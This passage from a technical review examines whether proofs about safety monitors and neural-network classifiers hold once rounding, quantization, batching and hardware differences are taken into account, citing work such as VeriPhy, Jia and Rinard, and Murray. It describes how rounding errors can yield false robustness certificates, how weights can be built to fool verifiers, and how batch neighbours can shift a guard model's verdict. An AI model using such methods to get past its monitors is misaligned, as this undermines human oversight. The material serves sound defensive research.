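After 8 hours the same error would have been only 0.027 seconds. The designers had expected the Patriot to move often and run for only a few hours in one place, and restarting it reset the clock. An error bound calculated for 8 hours of use would have been too small by a factor of more than 12 at Dhahran. Corrected software arrived there the day after the attack.

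### Carrying a proved monitor down to machine code

When a program stops with a warning, the vehicle must still do something next, and a robot on the ground usually brakes. *HELIX* (Zaliva, Zakowski and colleagues, 2026) generates code for a robot's safety monitor that reports "safe" if the distance to an obstacle is greater than a required distance. The required distance allows for braking and for how far the robot and the obstacle can move before the next check. If the monitor reports "unsafe", the robot makes an emergency stop. An earlier proof had shown that the monitor's formula is correct in exact arithmetic.

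Zaliva and colleagues aimed to rule out only a mistaken "safe", because it could cause a collision, while a mistaken "unsafe" only makes the robot stop unnecessarily. For positions within 5 kilometres of the origin and speeds of up to 20 metres per second, rounding can change the required distance by at most 2 × 10⁻¹³ metres and the measured distance by at most 9.1 × 10⁻¹³ metres. Their monitor reports "safe" only if the measured distance exceeds the required distance by more than the sum of these two errors, 1.11 × 10⁻¹² metres. This extra margin is about a hundredth of the width of an atom, so it will almost never cause a stop by itself.

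A proof shows that the generated code never reports "safe" when the exact formula gives "unsafe". The proof covers the code down to LLVM IR, a low-level language that ordinary compilers translate into machine code. It does not cover that translation, for which no verified compiler was available.

*VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018), an earlier project, does reach machine code. It starts from a mathematical model of a robot and its surroundings that an engineer has proved safe. Software then uses the proof to derive a monitor that checks each command before the robot carries it out. The monitor's formula uses real numbers, which an actual processor can hardly compute with in a reasonable time, as *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) points out.

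VeriPhy replaces each real number with an interval between two 32-bit integers. It rounds the lower end down and the upper end up, so the interval always contains the true value. A number too large for 32 bits becomes infinity instead of wrapping around to a wrong value.

A comparison of two intervals can be true, false or unknown. The test robot drove at up to 250 millimetres per second and took up to 220 milliseconds between checks, so it needed 55 millimetres of free space to keep moving. The condition would be true if the distance interval were 58 to 61 millimetres, false if it were 48 to 52, and unknown if it were 53 to 57. If the result is false or unknown, the monitor replaces the command with one that the engineer has proved safe, which for this robot means stopping. Bohrer and colleagues proved that every true or false result agrees with real-number arithmetic, and used a verified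 compiler to extend this guarantee to the processor's instructions.

In their trial, a small robot started 75 centimetres from an obstacle and drove straight towards it. The researchers tested a correct controller and one they had made speed up near the obstacle. The monitor overrode the faulty controller, and the robot stopped about 2.6 centimetres short of the obstacle. They report no excessive false alarms but give no rate.

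The robot's software stored distances in whole micrometres, so rounding introduced far less error than the distance sensor, which could be wrong by 3 centimetres. A distance of 75 centimetres was stored as 750,000, which fits easily in 32 bits. The software treated each reading as exact and relied on a separate safety margin of about 3 centimetres to cover the sensor error. The proof also assumes that the sensor and motor software works as specified and that the untrusted controller cannot overwrite the monitor's memory. A second monitor checks whether the surroundings behave as the model predicts. If an obstacle moves faster than the model allows, the robot can still try to stop, but the proof no longer guarantees that it will stop in time. *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic* summarises follow-up work that applied the approach to robots that follow a series of waypoints and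 extended it to a wider range of models.

### Why the method suits short formulas

These methods work because an engineer can write the whole check as a short formula with known input ranges. Zaliva and colleagues also restrict their programs to a fixed sequence of operations with no branches, so a single pass turns each program into one arithmetic expression. With branches, the analysis must also cover cases where exact arithmetic takes one path and floating-point arithmetic takes another, and the number of combinations of paths can grow very quickly.

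If ε had to cover the worst possible error in every operation of a large neural network, it could exceed the whole range of the network's scores, and the rewritten monitor would warn about almost everything. Researchers have therefore developed separate ways to bound rounding errors in networks.

Even with a tighter bound, a proof that rounding never changes the verdict would guarantee less for a safety classifier than for the aircraft and robot monitors. Their formulas define what counts as a conflict or a safe distance, so a monitor that agrees with exact arithmetic gives the right answer. A classifier's exact score only estimates whether a request is harmful, so a classifier with such a proof would still make every mistake it makes in exact arithmetic.

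## Does a proof about a neural network hold for the version that runs?

Researchers use software called a verifier to prove things about a neural network. The property they most often try to prove is robustness, which means that small changes to an input cannot change the network's answer. For an input x and a distance ε, the network is robust at x if

every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε gets the same class as x

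where ‖x′ − x‖ is the distance between the two inputs. (The last section used ε for a bound on rounding error. Here it is a distance between inputs.) If a monitor is robust at a camera image that it flags, no change smaller than ε can turn the alarm into an all-clear, whether the change comes from sensor noise or from an attacker.

A verifier is sound if it never certifies an input at which the network is not robust. A complete verifier also produces either a proof or a counterexample in every case. Many fast verifiers are incomplete because they overestimate how far the outputs can move, so they fail to certify some inputs at which the network is robust. This reduces coverage but not safety. A more serious problem is that most soundness proofs are about a network that computes with exact real numbers, while the network that runs rounds after nearly every step.

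### The first false guarantees

Jia and Rinard (2020) were the first to systematically use this gap to produce false guarantees, in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*. They trained two small networks, one on handwritten digits (MNIST) and one on small colour photographs (CIFAR-10), and checked them with MIPVerify, a complete verifier.

Most test images pass such a check easily, so Jia and Rinard first made images that barely passed. They dimmed a test image to the point where the verifier still certified it but would have rejected a version less than a ten-millionth darker. They then used the verifier to find the permitted change that brought the image closest to another class. Finally, they added random changes of up to 0.0000002 per pixel and kept those that narrowed the margin. Changes this small hardly affect the exact output, but they alter the rounding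 errors unpredictably, and some of those errors pushed the margin below zero.

The researchers ran each network in five ways, two on ordinary processors and three on graphics processors. With 32 images from each dataset, this gave 320 cases, and they found a false guarantee in 82 of them. Winograd, a fast method of computing convolutions, accounted for 32 of the 82. It rearranges the arithmetic and makes larger rounding errors than the other four methods. In 18 cases the random changes were unnecessary, because the running network already misclassified the image that the verifier had supplied.

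Jia and Rinard reject verifying a slightly larger distance than one claims, for example 0.1 for a claim of 0.09999, as a fix because nothing guarantees that the rounding error is smaller than the allowance. The slack in an incomplete verifier called CROWN did help in their tests, though. CROWN certified 29 of the 32 original digit images and none of the dimmed ones, so its overestimates kept it from certifying the borderline cases.

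### A running network can have several outputs

In exact arithmetic, a network has one output for each input. Szász and colleagues treat a deployed network's output as the set of all results that the hardware and software could produce, depending on the order of operations. A verifier is theoretically sound if its guarantee holds for the exact output, and practically sound if the guarantee holds for every output in the set.

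A sum of three numbers is enough to separate the two. Single-precision numbers just above 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, are 2 apart, so the order of addition matters:

(1 + 1) + 16,777,216 = 16,777,218

(16,777,216 + 1) + 1 = 16,777,216

Every step in the first line is exact. In the second line, rounding removes each added 1.

Many verifiers use interval arithmetic with outward rounding, as VeriPhy does. If a verifier adds the numbers in the first order, it never has to round, so its interval contains only the exact answer, 16,777,218. The verifier is therefore theoretically sound. But a chip that adds in the second order returns 16,777,216, which is outside the interval. If a monitor raised an alarm at 16,777,218, the verifier would prove that the alarm goes off, but on that chip it would not. Interval arithmetic in the second order gives an interval from 16,777,216 to 16,777,220, which contains both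 results.

A verifier could therefore account for every order by finding those that give the smallest and largest results, but no simple rule finds them. For the numbers 16,777,216, 1.25, 1.25 and 1.25, adding from largest to smallest gives 16,777,222 and adding from smallest to largest gives 16,777,220. Szász and colleagues suspect that the general search problem is NP-hard, which would mean no known method solves large cases efficiently. They think controlling the deployment is more promising. If the machine always uses one known order, precision and rounding rule, interval arithmetic that follows the same steps gives a bound that holds on that machine.

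Someone who controls a model's weights can build it to behave differently when the precision or hardware changes. Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers, and each missed at least one such model.

### Adding rounding error to a certificate

A different kind of verifier reduces the whole question to one comparison. It uses a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how quickly the margin between two classes can change. If the input moves by a distance d, the margin changes by at most L × d. In exact arithmetic the check is

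m(x) > L × ε

where m(x) is the gap between the highest class score and a rival's. If this holds for every rival, no input within ε of x gets a different class. With a margin of 3.2, L = 10 and ε = 0.3, the margin has to exceed 3.0, so the input passes.

Software calculates the constant L once per network by multiplying the spectral norms of the layers' weight matrices, then reuses it for every input. A matrix's spectral norm is the greatest factor by which it can stretch a vector. Because the same L has to hold for all inputs, it usually overstates how fast the margin changes near any particular one.

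Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, asked whether this overestimate is large enough to absorb the network's rounding errors. Murray tested a certifier that earlier researchers had formally verified and that calculates in exact fractions, so any false certificate had to come from rounding in the network. To find one, Murray started from a test image, crossed into another class, and then repeatedly halved the distance back. The search produced two nearly identical images that the running network classified differently, although the certifier had certified one of them at a radius that included the other.

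Murray collected 30 such pairs for each of three image classifiers. The distances followed the precision of the format:

| Format in which the network ran | Radius of the false certificates |
|---|---|
| Double precision | 10⁻¹⁶ to 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| fp32 | 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| fp16 | 4 × 10⁻⁴ to 9 × 10⁻³ |

So the overestimate does not make the certifier sound. The standard radii for these classifiers are much larger, at 0.3, 0.25 and 0.141. At those radii, Murray searched around every certified test image for another image that the fp32 network would classify differently, and found none for the normally trained networks. The search could have missed some, but fp32 rounding errors are tiny compared with most images' slack. The certifier cannot verify this, because it never examines the network's arithmetic. There is much less room in fp16, where the largest radius in the table is about a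 sixteenth of the smallest standard one.

Choosing a larger L would not solve the problem. Rounding can move an output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are, so no constant limits the ratio between the two changes. Murray keeps the exact-arithmetic L and adds separate terms for the rounding error:

m̂(x) > L × ε + E₁ + E₂

Here m̂(x) is the margin that the running network computes, E₁ bounds the rounding error in the margin at x, and E₂ bounds it at any input within ε of x. Both terms are necessary because rounding affects the computed margin at x and at a nearby input x′. The computed margin at x differs from the exact margin there by at most E₁, the exact margin can fall by at most L × ε between x and x′, and the computed margin at x′ differs from the exact margin there by at most E₂. If E₁ and E₂ are 0.15 each in the example above, the margin has to exceed 3.3, so the input with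 a margin of 3.2 is no longer certified.

The error terms build up layer by layer. When a machine adds n products, rounding changes the result by at most γ times the sum of their absolute values, apart from a minute allowance for numbers near zero, with

γ = (1 + u)ⁿ − 1

where u is the unit roundoff of the format. Each layer can stretch the error it receives by roughly its spectral norm, and it adds a new error of its own. For a layer with 512 inputs, γ is about 0.00003 in fp32 and 0.28 in fp16.

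This bound holds for any order of addition. For the three-number sum, it allows an error of about 3, which covers both 16,777,216 and 16,777,218. The bound assumes that the machine rounds every operation to the nearest value, as the IEEE standard prescribes. Fused operations, specialised graphics-processor routines and low-precision accelerators can depart from that rule, and the theory does not yet cover them.

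The bound also fails if a number overflows, as Gemma's fp16 activations did in Khatri's experiments. The certifier therefore has to show, layer by layer, that no input within ε can cause an overflow. Murray checked the theory with the proof assistant Rocq, but the certifier is a Python program that has not been proved correct.

### What the guarantee costs

The new check certifies fewer inputs because it requires a larger margin. Murray measured this reduction on six networks that run in fp32. The percentages are the shares of test inputs that received a certificate.

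| Test set | ε | Exact arithmetic | fp32, worst-case bounds | fp32, measured bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.3 | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 0.25 | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| Colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 0.141 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
| Particle-physics events (HIGGS) | 0.1 | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| Characters, 62 classes (EMNIST-ByClass) | 0.3 | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
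| Characters, 47 classes (EMNIST-Balanced) | 0.3 | 77.75% | 74.06% | 76.24% |

The last column uses measurements a developer can make before deployment. The developer runs the same fp32 weights in double precision and measures how far the result differs from the fp32 run. The double-precision run has a very small error bound, so the measured difference plus that bound is a proven limit on the fp32 error at that input. Measured activation sizes also replace some worst-case estimates for nearby inputs.

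CIFAR-10 loses far more than the others because it combines large inputs with a small radius. Rounding errors grow with the size of the inputs, while L × ε grows with the radius. CIFAR-10's rounding terms are on average 1.09 times as large as L × ε, compared with 0.08 times for the 62-class character network. The character network has the same architecture but loses only 1.2 percentage points, so network size doesn't explain the difference. Width has a smaller effect. When Murray widened the layers of the physics network from 128 to 1,024 neurons, the loss with worst-case bounds rose from 0.4 to 5.9 points. Using measurements instead reduced it to 1.4 points or less.

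Numerical precision has the largest effect on how many inputs the certifier can certify. In double precision, the guarantee does not reduce that number for any of the models, but in fp16 the certifier cannot certify any inputs.

According to Murray, ERAN is the only other public verifier that accounts for floating-point rounding in networks of this size. ERAN's fp32 mode verified almost nothing on four of the five image models, so Murray compared the new certifier with a more lenient version of ERAN that counts only part of the fp32 rounding. Murray measured the share of images that each tool could certify and the network classified correctly. After accounting for rounding, the new certifier kept at least 98% of its exact-arithmetic result on four models and 77% on CIFAR-10. ERAN kept 99.6% on MNIST but between 1% and 70% on the other four, even though it had to cover a smaller set of changed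 images.

On CIFAR-10, ERAN verified 41% of images in exact arithmetic and the Lipschitz check verified 36%. With fp32 rounding included, ERAN fell to 3% and the Lipschitz check to 28%. ERAN is more precise in exact arithmetic because it analyses each neuron separately, but it also adds a rounding allowance to every product, and these allowances compound from layer to layer. The cruder Lipschitz check verified more images in fp32 because it adds its rounding allowance only once, to the final margin.

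### Running the check as a monitor

Murray's certifier needs between 5 seconds and about 3 minutes to prepare each network. With worst-case bounds, it then takes 2 to 8 milliseconds per input on a laptop, while ERAN took 92 to 547 milliseconds on a data-centre graphics processor. A check this fast could run beside a classifier as a runtime safety monitor. It would subtract L × ε, E₁ and E₂ from each input's margin. If the result was not positive, the system could pass the input to a person or a slower model.

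An operator could also set ε to zero, leaving only the rounding terms. Any input that passed would then be certain to get the same class as in exact arithmetic. Titolo and colleagues' warnings about unstable tests serve the same purpose for short programs.

Such a monitor would be more useful for some tasks than others. At the standard radii, it would flag 4.5% of the MNIST test images and 81% of the CIFAR-10 images. A certified class can also be wrong. The network misclassified about one in ten of the CIFAR-10 images certified using worst-case bounds.

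### Networks that compute with integers

Another remedy for floating-point error, which Jia and Rinard suggest, is to stop using floating point. A fully quantized network stores both its weights and its activations as integers. Each layer multiplies and adds integers, scales the total down, drops the digits that no longer fit, and clips the result to the available range.

Integer arithmetic makes rounding easier to bound. Integer addition is exact as long as the total fits in the register, so the order of addition doesn't affect the result. Rounding happens only at the scaling step, where it changes the value by less than one unit. Szász and colleagues therefore mention fixed-point arithmetic, which uses integers with an implied binary point, as a possible route to practical soundness.

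The benefit depends on using integer arithmetic throughout. A guard model quantized with GPTQ or AWQ usually still adds numbers in floating point, so the order of the additions can affect the result.

Easier rounding does not mean that a proof about the original network carries over. Sena, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking*, give a small example:

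f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(2x₁ − 3x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + 4x₂)

Sena and colleagues give an example of a neural network whose output must be at least 2.7. The network uses ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. For the input (0.749, 0.498), exact arithmetic gives an output of 0.004 + 2.741 = 2.745, so the property holds. With a fixed-point format that has 6 bits after the binary point, they report an output of 2.6867, which violates the property.

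A hand calculation nearly reproduces this figure. Numbers in this format are multiples of 1/64, so rounding the inputs down gives 0.734375 and 0.484375, and the output is 0.015625 + 2.671875 = 2.6875. Rounding to the nearest multiple instead gives inputs of 0.75 and 0.5 and an output of 2.75, which satisfies the property. A proof about a quantized network therefore has to specify the rounding rule as well as the number of bits.

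Using more bits does not always help either. Suppose the same network rounds its inputs to the nearest value, and the output must be at least 2.748:

| Bits after the binary point | Output | At least 2.748? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | No |
| 2 to 7 | 2.75 | Yes |
| 8 | 2.746 | No |
| Exact arithmetic | 2.745 | No |

A result at one bit width does not establish what happens at a higher or lower one. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić, 2020) describes earlier work by Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner, who constructed a network that satisfies or violates a property depending on the precision. They also saw this in networks from practice. These findings confirm that precision can change whether a property holds, but not how often it does so in trained networks, or whether robustness tends to rise or fall as the number of bits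 changes.

Someone who quantizes a monitor may care less about robustness than about whether the quantized version can give a different verdict from the original. Differential verifiers bound the difference between a network's outputs and those of its quantized version over a whole region of inputs. But Murray points out that these verifiers assume both versions compute in real arithmetic.

### Proofs about the exact integers

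To verify an integer network exactly, researchers translate every operation, including rounding and clipping, into a logical formula about bits. They add the condition that a permitted input violates the property, then use a program called an SMT solver to check whether any input satisfies the formula. If the solver shows that none does, the property holds for the network as it runs.

These formulas quickly become hard to solve. In exact arithmetic, a ReLU network consists of linear pieces, which efficient methods from linear programming can handle. Rounding turns each piece into a staircase with a very large number of steps. Henzinger and colleagues shortened the formulas, mainly by first working out which values each neuron could take and then removing cases that could never occur. They tested a 6-bit digit classifier with 52,650 parameters, and let every pixel change by up to a given number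 of integer steps:

| Largest change per pixel | Cases solved by the best earlier method | Cases solved with the shorter formulas |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.9% | 100% |
| 2 | 20.2% | 94.9% |
| 3 | 2.1% | 74.0% |
| 4 | 1.0% | 55.7% |

Sena and colleagues apply similar solvers to the program code that implements a network, rather than to a mathematical description of it. They replace smooth activation functions with lookup tables, so the method is not limited to ReLU. They verified networks with hundreds of neurons in less than an hour.

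Quantization may also make verification harder in theory. For exact-arithmetic networks and properties made of linear inequalities, verification is NP-complete, which means that a counterexample may take very long to find, but a computer can check a proposed one quickly with the right supporting information. Henzinger and colleagues proved that verifying quantized networks is PSPACE-hard if the property can refer to individual bits, and they concluded that quantization itself adds difficulty. A PSPACE-hard problem is at least as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time, a class that researchers believe to be harder than NP.

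Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, dispute that reading. They show that when a network's weights are already in a fixed-precision format, the problem remains NP-complete, even for properties about individual bits. They attribute the extra difficulty in the earlier result to its richer language for properties. The earlier proof also relied on extremely wide numbers. A width of a billion bits can be written in ten digits, so a short problem description can define an enormous computation. An 8-bit network on a real chip doesn't use such wide numbers. The PSPACE result is therefore no reason to avoid integer monitors, although the staircases still slow solvers down.

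### Training a network to be verifiable

Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify. *Quantization-aware Interval Bound Propagation for Training Certifiably Robust Quantized Neural Networks* (Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to do this for 8-bit networks. During training, the method passes a range of values for each pixel through the network, including its integer rounding, to get lower and upper bounds on each class score. It penalises the network whenever the lower bound for the correct class does not exceed the upper bounds for all the others.

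Their verifier uses the same intervals. If the bounds do not prove an input safe, it searches for a counterexample, and if it finds none, it splits the interval in two and tries each half. Because the number of integer inputs is finite, this process always ends with a proof or a counterexample, given enough time. The verifier also runs on graphics processors, unlike the SMT methods.

The verifier certified correct answers for 95.6% of the MNIST test images and 59.8% of the Fashion-MNIST images, allowing each pixel to change by up to four integer steps and with a limit of 20 seconds per image. Henzinger and colleagues had reached 53% and 36% with their smaller network, on a subset of the images. Nearly all the improvement seems to come from the training, since splitting intervals only reduced the share of undecided MNIST images from 3.51% to 3.47%.

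The approach failed on CIFAR-10. One setting produced a network that was 83.1% accurate, but the verifier could not certify any images. With another, the verifier could certify 28.4% of images for a change of one step, but the network was only 30.0% accurate. Larger networks on all three datasets were also accurate but not certifiable. Lechner and colleagues attribute the problem to the limited range of 8-bit numbers. As the intervals widen from layer to layer, their endpoints reach the limits of that range, where the training signal becomes zero.

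### How large a network can verifiers handle?

Verifiers that account for the arithmetic of the running network can now handle networks with a few million parameters, if the network is simple and runs in fp32. Murray's smallest model has 216,000 parameters, and the largest physics network has five hidden layers of 1,024 neurons, or about 4.2 million weights. Methods that analyse the network as a floating-point program do less well. Murray cites a 2025 benchmark for these methods by Manino and colleagues, which has networks of up to 170,000 parameters, and existing tools solve few of its problems.

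Lipschitz certificates that ignore rounding in the network already exist for models with billions of parameters, but a guard model with one billion parameters is more than 200 times the size of the largest network that Murray certified with rounding included. Language models also use smooth activation functions, which introduce their own rounding errors, and residual connections, which add a layer's input back to its output. Murray's certificate doesn't cover either. Murray expects each to need only one more term in the error bound, but nobody has added these terms yet.

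The number format is a bigger obstacle, because guard models usually run at 16 bits or fewer. The fp16 result assumes that the machine rounds every intermediate sum to fp16, but matrix hardware often keeps these sums in fp32. For a sum of 4,096 products, γ is about 6.4 with fp16 additions and 0.00024 with fp32 additions. Murray lists this kind of hardware as future work, and a bound that modelled it could make certificates possible in formats where the certifier now proves nothing.

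Current methods could bound the rounding error in a simple activation probe, because it computes little more than one sum of products per token. But the bound would cover only the probe's own arithmetic. The activations it reads already contain rounding errors from every layer of the language model, and no current certificate limits those.

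## Why can the same monitor answer differently on another machine or in another batch?

A monitor can give a different verdict on the same input even when its weights, threshold and number format haven't changed. This can happen when the server gets busier, after a restart, or when the monitor moves to other software or another chip. In most of these cases, the machine adds the same numbers in a different order, so it rounds differently and produces a slightly different score.

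### How other requests can change a score

A server running a language model usually returns exactly the same results when it receives exactly the same set of requests. Differences between runs are commonly attributed to the cores of a graphics processor each adding their part of a sum to a shared total as soon as they finish, which makes the order of addition depend on timing. Horace He found in Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) that this explanation rarely applies to language models, because running them usually doesn't involve additions of this kind. When he multiplied the same two bf16 matrices 1,000 times on a graphics processor, he got the same bits every time.

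But the set of requests keeps changing, and no single user controls it. The change can reach a monitor's verdict in four steps:

1. The server groups waiting requests into a batch, so the batch size depends on traffic.
2. The software picks a kernel, which is a routine that runs on the chip, to suit the shape of the batch. With a large batch, each core can work out whole sums by itself. With a small one there may not be enough work to go round. A result of 1,024 × 1,024 numbers, cut into tiles of 128 × 128, occupies only 64 cores, and an NVIDIA H100 has 132. The kernel may then divide each sum among several cores and combine their partial sums.
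3. The new grouping changes the rounding.
4. Later layers carry the difference to the score, where it can flip a verdict with a small margin.

*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the third step by adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. In bf16, the next number above 1 is 1.0078. If one core adds the two small numbers to 1 one at a time, each sum rounds back to 1. If another core adds the small numbers to each other first, it gets 0.0043, which is just over half the step from 1 to 1.0078, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. A monitor that raises an alarm above 1 would do so only in the second case. In fp32 both orders give the same answer. Doing the sums in fp32 is not enough if the hardware still rounds to bf16 between layers, because that rounding can turn a tiny difference into a whole bf16 step.

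A system is batch-invariant if the result for one request does not depend on the other requests in the same batch, and ordinary servers do not have this property. Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters, which always emitted its highest-scoring token. Of the 1,000 responses, 80 were distinct. All the responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 responses were identical.

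A monitor's answer can also depend on how the server divides up a single request. If the server adds up attention results in blocks of 32 tokens, a 128-token text takes four blocks. But if it has already stored the first 80 tokens and handles the other 48 separately, it needs three blocks for the stored tokens and two for the rest, so it combines five partial results instead of four. A guard model that rereads a growing conversation could therefore score the same text differently depending on how much of it the server had stored.

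Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that a model's results depended on the size of the batch but not on the text of the other requests. When the model read a prompt of more than about 4,000 tokens, batch size no longer affected the results, because the software used the same kernels regardless. When the model generated tokens one at a time, some neighbouring batch sizes, such as 4 and 5, gave identical results, but this became rarer as the text grew longer.

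### How the number format adds to the variation

Most of this evidence comes from models that write text, where one changed token alters everything after it. Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026), in *Same Text, Different Prediction*, asked whether classifiers, which read a text once and return a label, vary in the same way. They trained 180 small classifiers on tasks such as recognising sentiment or news topics, and kept the 158 that did clearly better than chance.

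In fp32, changing the batch shape altered no labels in 226,104 comparisons, and every probability moved by less than 0.00001. In bf16, such a change moved one prediction's probability by 56.7 percentage points, the largest shift, though labels changed mainly where the margin was small. These shifts still matter for a monitor with a fixed probability threshold, such as HaloGuard.

The classifier's design also affected how many labels changed. Kasa and colleagues moved their models from fp32 on a GPU to 8-bit integers on a CPU, which changed the chip, the number format and the code all at once. Classifiers with a separate output layer for the labels changed about 0.3% of their labels. Those that predict a label as a token, as many guard models do, changed about 2%. Classifiers that calculate how likely the whole text is under each label changed 5.6% on average and 39% in the worst case. These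 classifiers add up a score for every token, so the possible error grows with the text's length.

Quantization can also let the content of one request affect another. Some 8-bit schemes compute the scale for the activations separately for each batch, from the largest value in it. Suppose the largest value is 2.54, so the scale is 0.02. An activation of 0.34 becomes the integer 17 and reads back as 0.34. If a neighbouring request contains a value of 12.7, the scale rises to 0.1, and the same activation becomes 3 and reads back as 0.30. In batches of 256, replacing the neighbouring requests changed about 3.7% of the whole-text classifiers' labels. In principle, someone who could get a text into the same batch as another person's request could change the monitor's score for that request. If the developer fixes the scale in advance, other requests can't affect it.

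A few quantized models give different results from run to run even when nothing has changed. Cankaya traced this to kernels that convert stored integers back to floating point and let cores add their results in whatever order they finish. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model in GPTQ format gave varying results with one such kernel, exllama. It gave identical results with a different kernel, marlin, and so did an AWQ version of the model. An operator can therefore sometimes stop run-to-run variation in a 4-bit guard model by changing one software setting.

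The largest effect that Kasa and colleagues measured came from padding, not rounding, although an operator could easily mistake it for numerical noise. Software pads shorter texts with blank tokens so that it can process texts of different lengths together. In GPT-2 classifiers, the blanks came first and raised the position number of every real token, so the model received a different input. This changed the label in about one in five comparisons. Numbering only the real tokens, both in training and in use, removed the effect. No labels changed with a Qwen3 model, which encodes the distance between tokens rather than their absolute positions.

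### How many verdicts flip when nobody changes the model?

A developer who compares a monitor with its quantized version changes more than the weights. The quantized version often runs in a different engine (the software that serves the model) and always in a newly started server, and its batches may differ. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (Blagojevich and Sunderland, 2026) measured how many decisions each of these changes flips by itself. The noise floor is the rate at which decisions flip when nobody has deliberately changed the model.

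Blagojevich and Sunderland used two decision models from Cloudflare, Clef-flash with 9 billion parameters and Clef with 27 billion. Each model picks one option from a fixed list, such as which of 77 requests a bank customer is making or whether an AI agent should call a tool. None of the twelve tasks is about harmful content, but the answers have the same form as a monitor's verdict. They took the first 200 items of each task, 2,400 decisions in all, and ran every version on one NVIDIA GB10 machine.

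| What changed | Flips, 9B model | Flips, 27B model |
|---|---|---|
| Restart of llama.cpp, bf16 | 0 | 0 |
| Restart of vLLM, bf16 | 0 | 4 (0.17%) |
| Restart of vLLM, FP8 | 5 (0.21%) | 0 |
| Restart of vLLM, NVFP4 | 20 (0.83%) | 22 (0.92%) |
| Engine, from transformers to llama.cpp | 6 (0.25%) | 16 (0.67%) |
| Engine, from transformers to vLLM | 8 (0.33%) | 13 (0.54%) |
| Batch size, from 1 to 8 | 8 (0.33%) | 15 (0.62%) |
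| Kernel for one type of layer | 10 (0.42%) | 14 (0.58%) |
| Quantization to 8 bits (GGUF) | 21 (0.88%) | 25 (1.04%) |
| Quantization to 8 bits (FP8) | 51 (2.12%) | 39 (1.62%) |
| Quantization to 4 bits (GGUF) | 139 (5.79%) | 84 (3.50%) |
| Quantization to 4 bits (NVFP4) | 139 (5.79%) | 136 (5.67%) |

The last four rows compare each quantized version with a bf16 version in the same engine. Quantizing to 4 bits flipped far more decisions than anything else, and quantizing to 8 bits flipped far fewer. The 8-bit GGUF version of the 9B model flipped 21 decisions, probably because of quantization, since it runs in llama.cpp, where restarting the bf16 version flipped none. Restarting the NVFP4 version, by contrast, flipped 20.

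Blagojevich and Sunderland wrote down five predictions before analysing any quantization results, and two of them failed. They expected FP8 to flip no more decisions than a bf16 restart, but in the 9B model FP8 flipped 51 and the restart flipped none. They also expected a change of engine to flip at least as many decisions as 8-bit quantization, but it flipped 6 or 8, while 8-bit quantization flipped 21 or 51. Both predictions also failed for the 27B model, although its 16 flips from switching to llama.cpp are hard to distinguish statistically from the 25 flips in the 8-bit GGUF version. The other three predictions held in both models: 4-bit quantization flips more decisions than any other source, switching a kernel flips some decisions but no more than a vLLM restart can, and llama.cpp gives identical results after a restart.

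This kernel handles a type of layer called Gated DeltaNet. The transformers library chooses among three implementations based on which packages are installed, and the version in the study did not report which one it chose. Installing unrelated software could therefore flip 10 to 14 of 2,400 decisions without anyone noticing.

It is only partly clear why llama.cpp repeats its decisions exactly and vLLM does not. The llama.cpp server handled one request at a time, so its batches never varied. The vLLM server had 16 requests in progress, so its restart figures include changes in batching. When the researchers started the 27B model's NVFP4 version a third time, it differed from the second start in 4 decisions and from the first in 22. Comparing only the last two starts would have underestimated the noise by a factor of more than five. The first server had compiled its code from scratch and worked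 through longer files, and the researchers could not tell which of these mattered.

Restarts changed which decisions flipped but barely changed how many. The three NVFP4 servers flipped 137, 139 and 137 decisions compared with the original bf16 model. Scores could also change without flipping a decision. In one comparison without quantization, fewer than 7% of the items had exactly the same scores, but only 4 of 2,400 decisions flipped.

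Across all 31,275 questions, most flips came from questions where the original model was unsure. The 9B model's top probability was below 0.7 on 16% of the questions, which accounted for 86% of the NVFP4 flips and all the 8-bit GGUF flips. NVFP4 also flipped 11 of the 18,125 questions on which the original was at least 90% confident. In one task, the model must notice requests that fit none of the listed options, much as an out-of-distribution detector does. The 4-bit versions flipped 2.0 to 2.6% of those requests but only 0.2% of the ordinary ones. These flips went in both directions, so recall did not fall measurably at 4 bits, but it fell by 0.66 points in FP8.

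The ranking of the causes is more reliable than the exact rates, which come from one machine, one family of models and two or three starts per version. Cankaya found a similar ranking when comparing the size of numerical differences on other NVIDIA chips. The number format had the largest effect, followed by the attention code, the GPU model and then factors such as batch size.

### Can the batch decide whether a model refuses?

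The most direct evidence on a model's own refusals comes from *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026). It combines four studies that each give the same prompt to the same model under different batch conditions and compare the labels of the answers.

In the first study, software labelled the answers of three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. On safety prompts 0.51% of the labels changed, compared with 0.14% on ordinary tasks such as exam questions. Kadadekar read 63 of the changed answers and judged that only 17 showed a real change in behaviour. Most of the rest were refusals in different words, which the software had misread. This reduces the estimated rate to about 0.16%, though the figure is rough because only one person judged the answers.

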